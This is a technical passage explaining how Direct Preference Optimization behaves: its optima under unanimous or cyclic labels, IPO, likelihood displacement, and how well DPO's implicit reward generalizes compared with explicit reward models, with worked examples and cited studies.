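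The effect of beta (λ in SPIN) grows over several rounds of SPIN, because each round starts from the model the last one produced. With λ at 0.5 and perfect training, the first round takes the model from 20/30/50 to 85/14/1 and the second takes it back to 20/30/50, so it would alternate between the two forever. Each round multiplies the log-ratio between the model and the expert by 1 − 1/λ, apart from a constant, so repeated perfect training converges only if λ is above 0.5. Chen and colleagues likewise observe that a larger λ makes training more stable as the model nears the expert. Real training stops well short of the optimum in each round, which also dampens the swings.

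### Unanimous labels

If every labeler prefers answer A to answer B, the DPO loss falls toward zero as the reward gap between A and B grows. It is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.049 at a gap of 3 and 0.0067 at a gap of 5. No finite gap minimizes the loss, so training pushes the probability of B relative to A toward zero.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the Bradley–Terry model, which can represent a certain preference only as an infinite difference in reward. No finite penalty for leaving the reference policy can outweigh an infinite reward. Beta therefore no longer affects the optimum, although it can still slow progress toward it, as Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*.

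The labels for a pair can all agree even when people's preferences differ. If 80% of people prefer A and three people chosen at random label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose A, and a single label always agrees with itself. Fisch and colleagues point out that many datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, while the models have billions of weights to fit them. By contrast, OpenAI's CoVal dataset contains several people's preferences over the same answers, and Holliday and colleagues found that 1,320 of its 1,399 sets of preferences meet the condition for a finite optimum.

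Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem on three answers, with one label per pair. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. DPO moved all the probability to A at every value of beta they tried. Cloning the chosen answers from the same data would give A two thirds of the probability and B one third.

An explicit reward model is trained with the same loss, so an infinite reward gap would minimize it too. Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite and lets the KL penalty limit how far the policy moves. Suppose the reward gap stays at 3, and A and B start out equally likely. Reinforcement learning with beta at 10 would then raise A only to 57%. A DPO run that stopped at the same gap would give the same policy, so the limit on the reward protects RLHF, rather than the second stage. A limited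 gap may also explain why DPO did well in Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment experiment, where the labels were unanimous but training was finite.

Disagreement among labelers has a similar effect. If one label in twenty favors B, the optimal gap falls from infinity to log 19, or 2.9. Random labeling errors therefore make the optimal gap less extreme, but they also make it understate the difference in quality.

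IPO, the method that Azar and colleagues propose, limits the gap directly. For each pair it minimizes

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

When beta is 0.1, the target for the log-ratio gap is 5, so reaching it multiplies the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by 148. The loss rises again once the gap exceeds the target. The next table shows the optimum when A always beats B and the reference policy gives each of them 50%.

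| Beta | A under DPO | IPO's target gap | A under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Approaches 100% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 | Approaches 100% | 0.5 | 62% |
| 10 | Approaches 100% | 0.05 | 51% |

IPO also fits a reward, but a different one. Azar and colleagues show that its optimum is the RLHF policy for a reward equal to an answer's chance of beating a randomly sampled answer. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so differences in it cannot become infinite. However, IPO does not recover the labelers' rewards even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. In a dataset that compares only A and B, a 73% preference for A produces an implicit reward gap of 0.23 instead of 1.

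Fisch and colleagues take the target from an explicit reward model instead, so a clear win can have a larger target than a narrow one. In their summarization experiments, this did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data, and better when the training pairs had an artificial length bias. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) uses finite targets for imitation, with a squared loss that pushes the reward of an expert's answers toward a fixed positive value and the reward of the model's own answers toward a fixed negative one.

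None of these losses determines what happens to an answer that appears in no pair. If labelers compare only A and B, a policy that gives C a 99% probability can have the same DPO loss as one that gives A 99%, as long as the ratio of A's probability to B's is the same in both.

### When the choice of pairs changes the optimum

In the ranked example, adding comparisons between A and C did not affect DPO. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that this stability is specific to the Bradley–Terry model. When labelers' choices depart from that model, the optimum still depends on how developers sample the pairs, even if they collect more labels.

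A group's preferences can depart from the model even when each member's are consistent. Suppose a third of labelers rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. With a uniform reference policy and beta at 1, the DPO optimum depends entirely on which pairs the labelers see.

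| Pairs that labelers compare, equally often | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| B–C and C–A | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| C–A and A–B | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| All three | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Each of the first three datasets looks like good evidence for a clear ranking, and DPO fits each one perfectly. Only the fourth reveals the cycle, and DPO ranks all three answers equally. Holliday and colleagues restate a known result that explains this tie. If every labeler ranks all the answers and the reference policy is uniform, DPO orders the answers by their total number of pairwise wins, as a Borda count does in an election.

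Full cycles may be uncommon. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* builds preferences among four answers from human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, using a randomly chosen quality for each pair. After filtering, 118 prompts had cycles and 4,924 had a consistent order, with stronger preferences between answers further apart in that order. But these ordered preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and when they don't, how pairs are sampled can still change the optimal probabilities.

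When users differ, a poor choice of pairs can also lower their average satisfaction. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user follows a separate Bradley–Terry model, and they compare the best achievable average satisfaction with the average a trained policy achieves. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case ratio of the first to the second either grows exponentially with how decisively users choose or has no limit, depending on how developers sample the pairs.

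IPO avoids infinite gaps, but its result depends on sampling even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, because its reward is a win rate against sampled answers. With the earlier rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and beta at 0.1, IPO makes A about 10 times as likely as B if nearly all sampled answers are A. If nearly all are C, it makes A only 4.5 times as likely as B, because both usually beat C. The order of the answers stays the same. DPO would make A 22,000 times as likely as B in either case.

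These results also assume that the model can represent any set of probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies models that cannot. With these models, DPO has to compromise between pairs and gives more weight to those that labelers compare more often, so what it learns depends on how the pairs are sampled, even with Bradley–Terry labels.

Sampling matters more when developers train in rounds and use the current model to write the answers for the next round. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* finds that if the reference policy is also replaced each round, clearly ordered preferences eventually drive all the probability to the top answer, while cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate. The paper mainly analyzes IPO but reaches the same qualitative conclusions for DPO. Keeping the reference policy fixed prevents all the probability from going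 to one answer, and mixing in answers from an older model can restore stability when preferences are cyclic.

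## What DPO training does to the probability of preferred answers

The worked example compared the optimum of each method, but real training moves toward the DPO optimum in small steps, and each step changes weights that all answers share. These steps often make the chosen answers less likely, which is evidence against the claim that DPO imitates them and, in some cases, against the claim that it learns a good reward.

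### The gradient

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which Rafailov and colleagues give as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,(g_c - g_r)\big], \qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big),$$

where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the chosen and the rejected answer's log-probabilities. The first term in the inner brackets pushes the probability of the chosen answer up, and the second pushes the probability of the rejected answer down. The weight $w$ is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected answer is the preferred one. It starts at 0.5, grows if the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward, and shrinks to about 0.05 once the chosen answer's implicit reward is higher by 3.

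The gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers is $-\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)]$. Like DPO's gradient, it has a term that raises the probability of the chosen answer, but the term's weight is constant and no second term lowers the probability of the rejected answer. Answers similar to the chosen one may therefore also gain probability. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to math problems. The log-probability of its incorrect solutions also rose and stayed close to that of the correct ones.

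DPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and its loss depends only on that gap for a given reference policy. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −100 and the rejected answer −105.

| | Chosen, log-probability | Rejected, log-probability | Implicit rewards | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −105 | 0 and 0 | 0.69 |
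| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −90 | −125 | 1 and −2 | 0.049 |
| Both fall | −120 | −155 | −2 and −5 | 0.049 |

The last two outcomes have the same loss, although the chosen answer is about 500 million times less likely in the last one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "likelihood displacement" for this effect, in which the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss.

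Whether a single step lowers the chosen answer depends on how much the two pushes interfere. With $g_c$ and $g_r$ again as the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step on one pair gives

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\;\propto\;\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\;\propto\; g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2.$$

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the first of these, and *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) extends the analysis to other losses, using the term gradient entanglement. If $g_c$ has length 1, $g_r$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers change by −0.6 and −2.4, respectively. Both answers become less likely, but the gap between their log-probabilities grows by 1.8.

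Displacement can happen in a single step only when answers share weights. In the worked example, the probabilities are freely adjustable, so a step on a single pair always raises the probability of the chosen answer.

### Falling rewards and the KL divergence

According to Razin and colleagues, several groups, including Pal and colleagues, observed in 2024 that chosen answers often lose probability during DPO training. Pal and colleagues suspected that pairs of answers with nearly identical wording caused this.

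Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argued that the decline is to be expected. Averaged over the reference policy's own answers, the implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which is zero before training and negative after any change. Developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which then resemble samples from it, so their average implicit reward should fall. In the team's summarization experiment, the implicit rewards of both answers fell after such fine-tuning while the gap grew. Without it, the chosen answers' rewards stayed above zero.

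The average log-probability of the chosen answers can therefore fall even when DPO learns the reward perfectly. In the worked example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, when labelers compare all three pairs and beta is 0.5, DPO recovers the rewards exactly, yet the average drops by 0.23. The middle answer wins a third of all comparisons, and the optimal policy cuts its probability from 33% to 12%.

The argument is about an average over the reference policy's answers, so it cannot explain why training on one pair would make that pair's chosen answer rare. It also does not show which answers gain probability.

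### Which answers gain probability

Razin and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which a model agrees or disagrees with a statement in a single token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred token, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
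|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" to "No" | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" to "Yes" | 98% → 39% | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" to "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes", and another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" to "Never" | 65% → 44% | "Yeah" and "yes", and other forms of "no" |

The shift in the first row is harmless because the model still agrees. In the other three rows, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning. Displacement also occurred in models without the initial fine-tuning, and when IPO was used instead of DPO.

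This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It summarizes the text so far as a vector, and a token's raw score is the inner product of that vector and the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the summary in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose token vectors had just two coordinates, one for negation and one for informality, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 0) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). The difference is (−1, 1), so a step of that size changes the score of "Yes" by +3, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −3. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

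For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's summary vectors. The score is $H_c\cdot H_r-\|H_c\|^2$, where $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer. It has the same form as the condition on gradients, and a high score predicts that the chosen answer's probability will fall. To test this, they ranked the pairs in a standard dataset by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, and in low-scoring groups the chosen answers gained probability. Similarity of wording, the measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict displacement.

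One experiment used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model broke ties. Because the models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores raised refusal rates instead.

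### The push down on rejected answers

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied what happens when training only pushes a token's probability down. This raises the raw scores of all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and one large step pushes down the last. The new probabilities are 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains ten points, nearly all of them from the two middle tokens, which were not rejected. If the step pushes down the most likely token instead, it falls to 60% and the other three all gain.

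When training pushes down an answer that is already very unlikely, most other answers become less likely too. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In DPO, the push up on the chosen answer cancels the effect while the chosen and rejected answers share the same text, but not after they diverge. None of the answers they tracked became likelier during DPO. They infer that the lost probability goes to whatever was already most likely, which may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. Their analysis also gives a reason to use on-policy data, because rejected answers that the model itself generated are rarely so unlikely.

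Later work has looked for ways to limit the push down:

- *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm favors the rejected answer. Halving a probability of 2% changes the loss as much as doubling one of 40%, so the push down can dominate training. The paper also confirms a shift of probability toward answers outside the data.
- *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to updates along directions in which the loss curves sharply, and reduces it with an optimizer that avoids them.
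- *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push only on rejected answers that are already very unlikely.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues against entirely removing either half of the DPO gradient, the push up on preferred answers or the push down on rejected ones. Wang and colleagues collected the answers that a model gives at the end of DPO training, then measured at earlier points whether each half was moving the model toward those answers. On prompts like the training prompts, most of the movement toward them came from the push up. On related prompts from another dataset, the push up moved the model toward them early in training while the push down moved it away, and later the two switched roles. Removing either half only while it was moving the model away from its final answers still lowered the model's win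 rate. A version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the push up to the push down beat standard DPO on all the models tested.

This result suggests that DPO resembles supervised imitation on familiar prompts, while its effect on unfamiliar prompts depends more on what the model learned to avoid. It might help explain why DPO improved Olmo 3 when imitating the chosen answers did not, although Wang and colleagues used much smaller models and different data.

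DPO can improve a model's writing even while making good answers less likely. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that a few tokens account for much of the fall in probability. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in an answer typically lost about 10. A drop of 10 in one token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, even if every other token is unchanged. The model may simply have stopped using one word, and would write something equally good in its place.

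### Evidence against imitation and against a sound reward

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answers, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that their average log-probability falls on test data too. A method that imitates the chosen answers should make them more likely, or at least no less likely, so this is good evidence against the view that DPO imitates whoever wrote them. It doesn't count against the narrower view that DPO imitates the labelers' choices, because a model can rank every pair correctly while both answers become less likely.

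A reward that generalizes well should move probability to better answers that are not in the training data, as RLHF also aims to do. In the refusal experiment, some probability moved from refusals to harmful answers instead. DPO's implicit reward is proportional to the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, so a compliant answer that gained probability has a positive reward and a refusal that lost probability has a negative one. The models had therefore fitted a reward that scored some harmful answers above the refusals that labelers would prefer. This shows that DPO can learn a bad reward, but it doesn't show that DPO learns no reward, since an explicit reward model can also misjudge answers outside its data.

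Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss follows from the RLHF objective and also from a second objective, which penalizes changes only to answers that appear in the data. If some unseen answer has at least as high a reward as those in the data, every optimum of this second objective cuts each answer in the data to at most 37% of its reference probability. (The figure is $1/e$, the ratio $t$ at which the per-answer penalty $t\log t$ is lowest.) The theorem does not prove that DPO training reaches such an optimum. It does show that the loss itself does not favor the RLHF solution over one that makes the answers in the data much less likely, so the outcome depends on the model and on how training proceeds.

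### Adding a fine-tuning term

The most common remedy adds the fine-tuning loss on chosen answers to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}.$$

This explicitly mixes preference learning and behavior cloning, with $\alpha$ setting the share of each. Pang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark. They had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each training problem, then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones.

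| Training, one round | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1% |

Four rounds of training with both losses combined reached 81.6%. The advantage came from applying them together, since applying them in sequence did worse than fine-tuning alone. The added term made the chosen solutions more likely during training, whereas plain DPO made them less likely.

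With the combined loss, the model learns mostly from the contrast between the two answers until it has separated them, then mostly by imitating the better one. Pang and colleagues set beta to 0.1 and $\alpha$ to 1, and divided the fine-tuning loss by the length of the answer. For a 200-token solution, the DPO part initially pushes the chosen answer up with a strength of 0.05, compared with 0.005 for the fine-tuning part. The two are about equal when the implicit reward gap reaches 3, and the fine-tuning part is stronger beyond that.

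For general chat, a small weight on the fine-tuning term may work best. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five weights and got the best results on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, with 0.03. At that weight, the fine-tuning term starts at about 6% of the size of the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment, adding the term also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering out similar pairs raised refusal rates more. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps such difficult pairs, changes how training uses them, and reports better results than DPO with the fine-tuning term.

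The fine-tuning term also brings back a weakness of imitation. In the worked example, if labelers compare only A and B, the DPO loss puts no limit on the probability of C. Adding a fine-tuning term of any weight makes C's optimal probability zero, even if C is the best answer. The term doesn't protect a good answer that loses by chance either. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, construct a case with three answers in which the starting model is already the best available, but the data rarely include the best answer. With at least 10% probability, that answer loses by chance and training makes the model substantially worse. Their proof covers DPO with and without the added term.

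Other remedies constrain the probabilities without relying on imitation alone. Afanasyev and Iov's loss includes a fine-tuning term but also penalizes very low probabilities for the tokens of rejected answers. Im and colleagues add no fine-tuning term and instead penalize any change in the two answers' combined probability, adjusted for length, so that what the rejected answer loses goes mainly to the chosen one. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% and general benchmark results by more than 9%, in relative terms. No remedy has become standard, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue. It proposes using ambiguous pairs only as local hints about the direction to move in, instead of training on them with a fixed loss.

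## How well DPO's implicit reward judges answers it has not seen

If DPO learns a reward, the implicit reward should correctly rank answers outside the training data. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. Random scores give 50%. Even an excellent reward can fall well short of 100%, because people disagree about which answer is better. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench*, a benchmark for reward models, that labeler disagreement limits accuracy on some popular test sets to between 60% and 70%.

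### Raw probability and the ratio to the reference

We can score an answer with a DPO model by its implicit reward or by its raw probability under the trained model. These scores often rank answers differently. Suppose beta is 0.1 and training changes the log-probabilities of two answers as follows.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference policy | −120 | −100 | Rejected |
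| Log-probability, trained model | −118 | −108 | Rejected |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.8 | Chosen |

The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly and predicts that 73% of labelers prefer the chosen answer. The model still gives the chosen answer a lower probability than the rejected one, because the chosen answer was much less likely before training. If 73% is the true figure, the model already fits this pair optimally, and more training should not reverse the order of the probabilities. So a model can recover the labelers' reward exactly and still be more likely to write the worse answer.

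In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that a range of public models trained with DPO or RLHF gave the preferred answer a higher raw probability than the rejected one less than 60% of the time. On one validation set, four 7-billion-parameter models scored between 40% and 42%, or 53% to 54% after dividing log-probabilities by length. Preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their raw probability. A perfectly trained model would usually have scored above 90%, so starting from the reference policy explains only a small part of the shortfall.

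The paper also proves how far the DPO loss must fall before the raw ranking is right. If the reference policy's log-probability is higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one by $c$, the loss on that pair must drop to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must reach 0.13 for the pair in the table and 0.007 for a pair with $c = 50$. The implicit reward, by contrast, ranks a pair correctly as soon as the loss is below its starting value of 0.69. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, the raw ranking had switched to the right order for fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially had wrong by the point of lowest validation loss.

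They consider raw probability the more important measure in practice, since the model writes answers according to its probabilities and not the ratio. But raw probability is an imperfect guide to the quality of those answers. In their experiments, raw ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's answers rose together early in training, but then accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The ratio is the right measure for judging whether DPO learns a reward, because the loss fits the ratio to the labels. The paper's title is therefore true of raw probabilities but does not cover implicit rewards.

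Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO models with and without the reference policy. Leaving it out lowered average accuracy by 4.5 to 18 points, and one model lost 49 points on safety questions. Using a similar but incorrect reference policy reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. Developers do not always say which reference policy they used, which makes it harder to use public DPO models as reward models.

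### Early comparisons with explicit reward models

Each prompt in *RewardBench* has one better and one worse answer, and people can usually verify the difference, such as a bug in a program. It also includes a section of older test sets of human preferences. The table shows two explicit reward models and two DPO models. Zephyr and the smaller explicit model both started from Mistral 7B.

| Model | Reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
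|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | Implicit | 91.6 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 53.5 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Explicit | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| Tülu 2 70B | Implicit | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |

The DPO models did well on chat, and slightly better than these explicit models on hard chat, which includes trick questions. On the older test sets, they were barely better than chance. Some explicit models had an advantage there because their developers had trained them on data from the same sources, but the Starling models did not. The models differed in training data as well as type, so the benchmark cannot show that DPO caused the gap. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and ignore differences in style. By contrast, among its nearly 40 models, those trained with DPO did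 better than comparable explicit ones.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, removed much of this uncertainty by training both implicit and explicit reward models themselves. They used three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, trained each on one of three preference datasets, and tested the results on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the two rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in more than 90%. Across all tests on unfamiliar data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. It also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the source of the answers changed.

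A gap of a few points can matter if the reward guides further training. Lin and colleagues started with a 2-billion-parameter model that DPO had already improved from 5.9% to 10.1% on an instruction-following benchmark. They ran two more rounds of DPO on new answers, using either the model's own implicit reward or the explicit reward from a separate reward model to pick the better and worse answers. The implicit reward raised the score to 11.1%, and the explicit reward raised it to 13.9%.

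### The same data, loss and base model

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the gap by training both kinds of reward model from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The models differed only in how they computed the score. An explicit reward model converts the whole answer into a vector, called a hidden representation, and multiplies it by a trained vector of weights. An implicit reward model adds up the log-ratios of the answer's tokens.

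The main experiment used six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat answers with preferences from GPT-4. Both kinds of reward model fit more than 99% of the training pairs. The researchers then tested them on new UltraFeedback pairs, on versions of those pairs in which GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish, and on math and code problems, which differed in subject from the training data. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six models and three runs of each.

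| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward did better on all the chat pairs. The implicit reward did much better on code and on one of the math sets, and equally well on the other math set. Both scored above chance on every set, though the explicit reward barely did so on RewardBench math. So the implicit reward can rank unseen answers, and the claim that it generalizes worse than the explicit reward is too broad.

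The results on math and code are harder to interpret. After training on math pairs from RewardMATH instead of chat data, both kinds of reward model reached 97% on new pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench math, the explicit reward then scored 98.8%, while the implicit reward scored 51.5%, below the 73.7% it had reached after training on chat. That earlier score is therefore weak evidence that the implicit reward can recognize correct mathematics in general. It may reflect wording that happened to be more common in the preferred chat answers.

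A more favorable explanation for code is that a small bug might change a score that adds up individual tokens, even when it hardly changes a summary of the whole program. The better and worse programs in *RewardBench* often differ in only one or two tokens. This explanation would also fit the result from *RM-Bench*, but nobody has tested it, and Razin, Lin and colleagues leave the cause open.

The size of the gap on familiar data is also uncertain. It was more than 10 points here, but Lin and colleagues found almost none. The small training set may explain the difference, because many wordings don't appear in its 2,000 pairs.

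### Why implicit rewards follow particular tokens

A smaller experiment shows the weakness more clearly. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Chosen answers expressed agreement in phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and rejected answers expressed disagreement in phrases such as "My judgement: no". The team trained four models on these pairs, then tested them on new phrases, with endings such as "certainly" and "absolutely" for agreement and "nope" for disagreement. Both kinds of reward model had ranked the original phrases perfectly. On the new ones, the explicit rewards were right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit rewards ranked nearly all the new phrases backwards, whereas they would have scored 50% if they had simply learned nothing about them.

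To explain this, Razin, Lin and colleagues work out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of an answer outside the pair. They simplify by keeping the hidden representations fixed, so that training adjusts only the final layer. For an explicit reward model, the change in the reward of a new answer $\bar y$ is

$$\Delta r(\bar y)\;\propto\; h_{\bar y}\cdot(h_c-h_r),$$

where $h_{\bar y}$, $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the representations of the new, chosen and rejected answers. The reward rises if the new answer's representation is more like that of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. Language models tend to represent phrases with similar meanings by similar vectors, so a step that rewards "yes" also rewards "certainly", even though the two have no tokens in common.

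In the simplest case for an implicit reward model, each answer is a single token. A token's raw score is again the inner product of the model's summary vector and the token's own vector. A training step changes the vectors of only the chosen and rejected tokens, so the raw scores of all other tokens stay the same. Their log-probabilities still shift, because probabilities must add up to one, but all by the same amount. If neither "certainly" nor "nope" appears in training, the difference between their implicit rewards therefore stays at zero however long training lasts. Accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%, no matter how well the model represents the tokens' meaning.

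Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "sure" 40% and "no" 10%, and a training step raises the raw score of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities change by +0.6 for "yes", −0.4 for "sure" and −1.4 for "no". "Sure" loses implicit reward even though it means the same as "yes", because the probabilities for that place in the answer must sum to 1.

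In longer answers, each token competes with tokens in similar positions elsewhere. The change in reward is a sum over all pairs of positions in the new answer and the training answers. For a token $a$ that follows the text $s$ in the chosen answer, and a token $\bar a$ that follows $\bar s$ in the new one, the term is $\rho\, h_s\cdot h_{\bar s}$, with

$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=\bar a]-\pi(\bar a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid\bar s)+\sum_v\pi(v\mid s)\,\pi(v\mid\bar s).$$

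The first part is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. Identical tokens always give a positive $\rho$. If the tokens differ, $\rho$ can be negative, most likely when each token would have fitted well in the other's place. With the probabilities above in both positions, $\rho$ is 0.42 for "yes" and "yes" but −0.48 for "yes" and "sure". Terms from the rejected answer have the opposite sign, so synonyms of a rejected word can gain reward. This may be why the models in the agreement experiment ranked the new phrases backwards.

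Real training also changes the hidden representations, which the theory does not cover. But the experiments trained all the weights, and the results on paraphrases still matched the theory's predictions. Varying the learning rate and beta did not change the pattern.

The experiments also count against two other explanations. An implicit reward depends on the model's representations partway through an answer, which might be misleading, and it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. The team therefore trained an explicit reward model on the average of all the representations in an answer, and an implicit one with no reference policy. Neither change removed the gap. (This does not conflict with Lambert and colleagues' finding, since they removed the reference policy from models that had been trained with one.)

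Another variant asks the language model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It scored 71.4% on the original chat pairs and 66.7% on the paraphrases, much closer to the explicit reward than to the implicit one. The implicit reward's weakness therefore comes from using the probabilities of the answer's own words, not from using a language model's probabilities as a score.

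### Recognizing a Hamiltonian cycle without finding one

Some researchers had suggested a different reason for the gap. An implicit reward model is also the model that writes the answers, so perhaps it has to learn to produce good answers in order to recognize them, which is often harder. (A related argument concerns why online training produces better policies, which is a separate question.)

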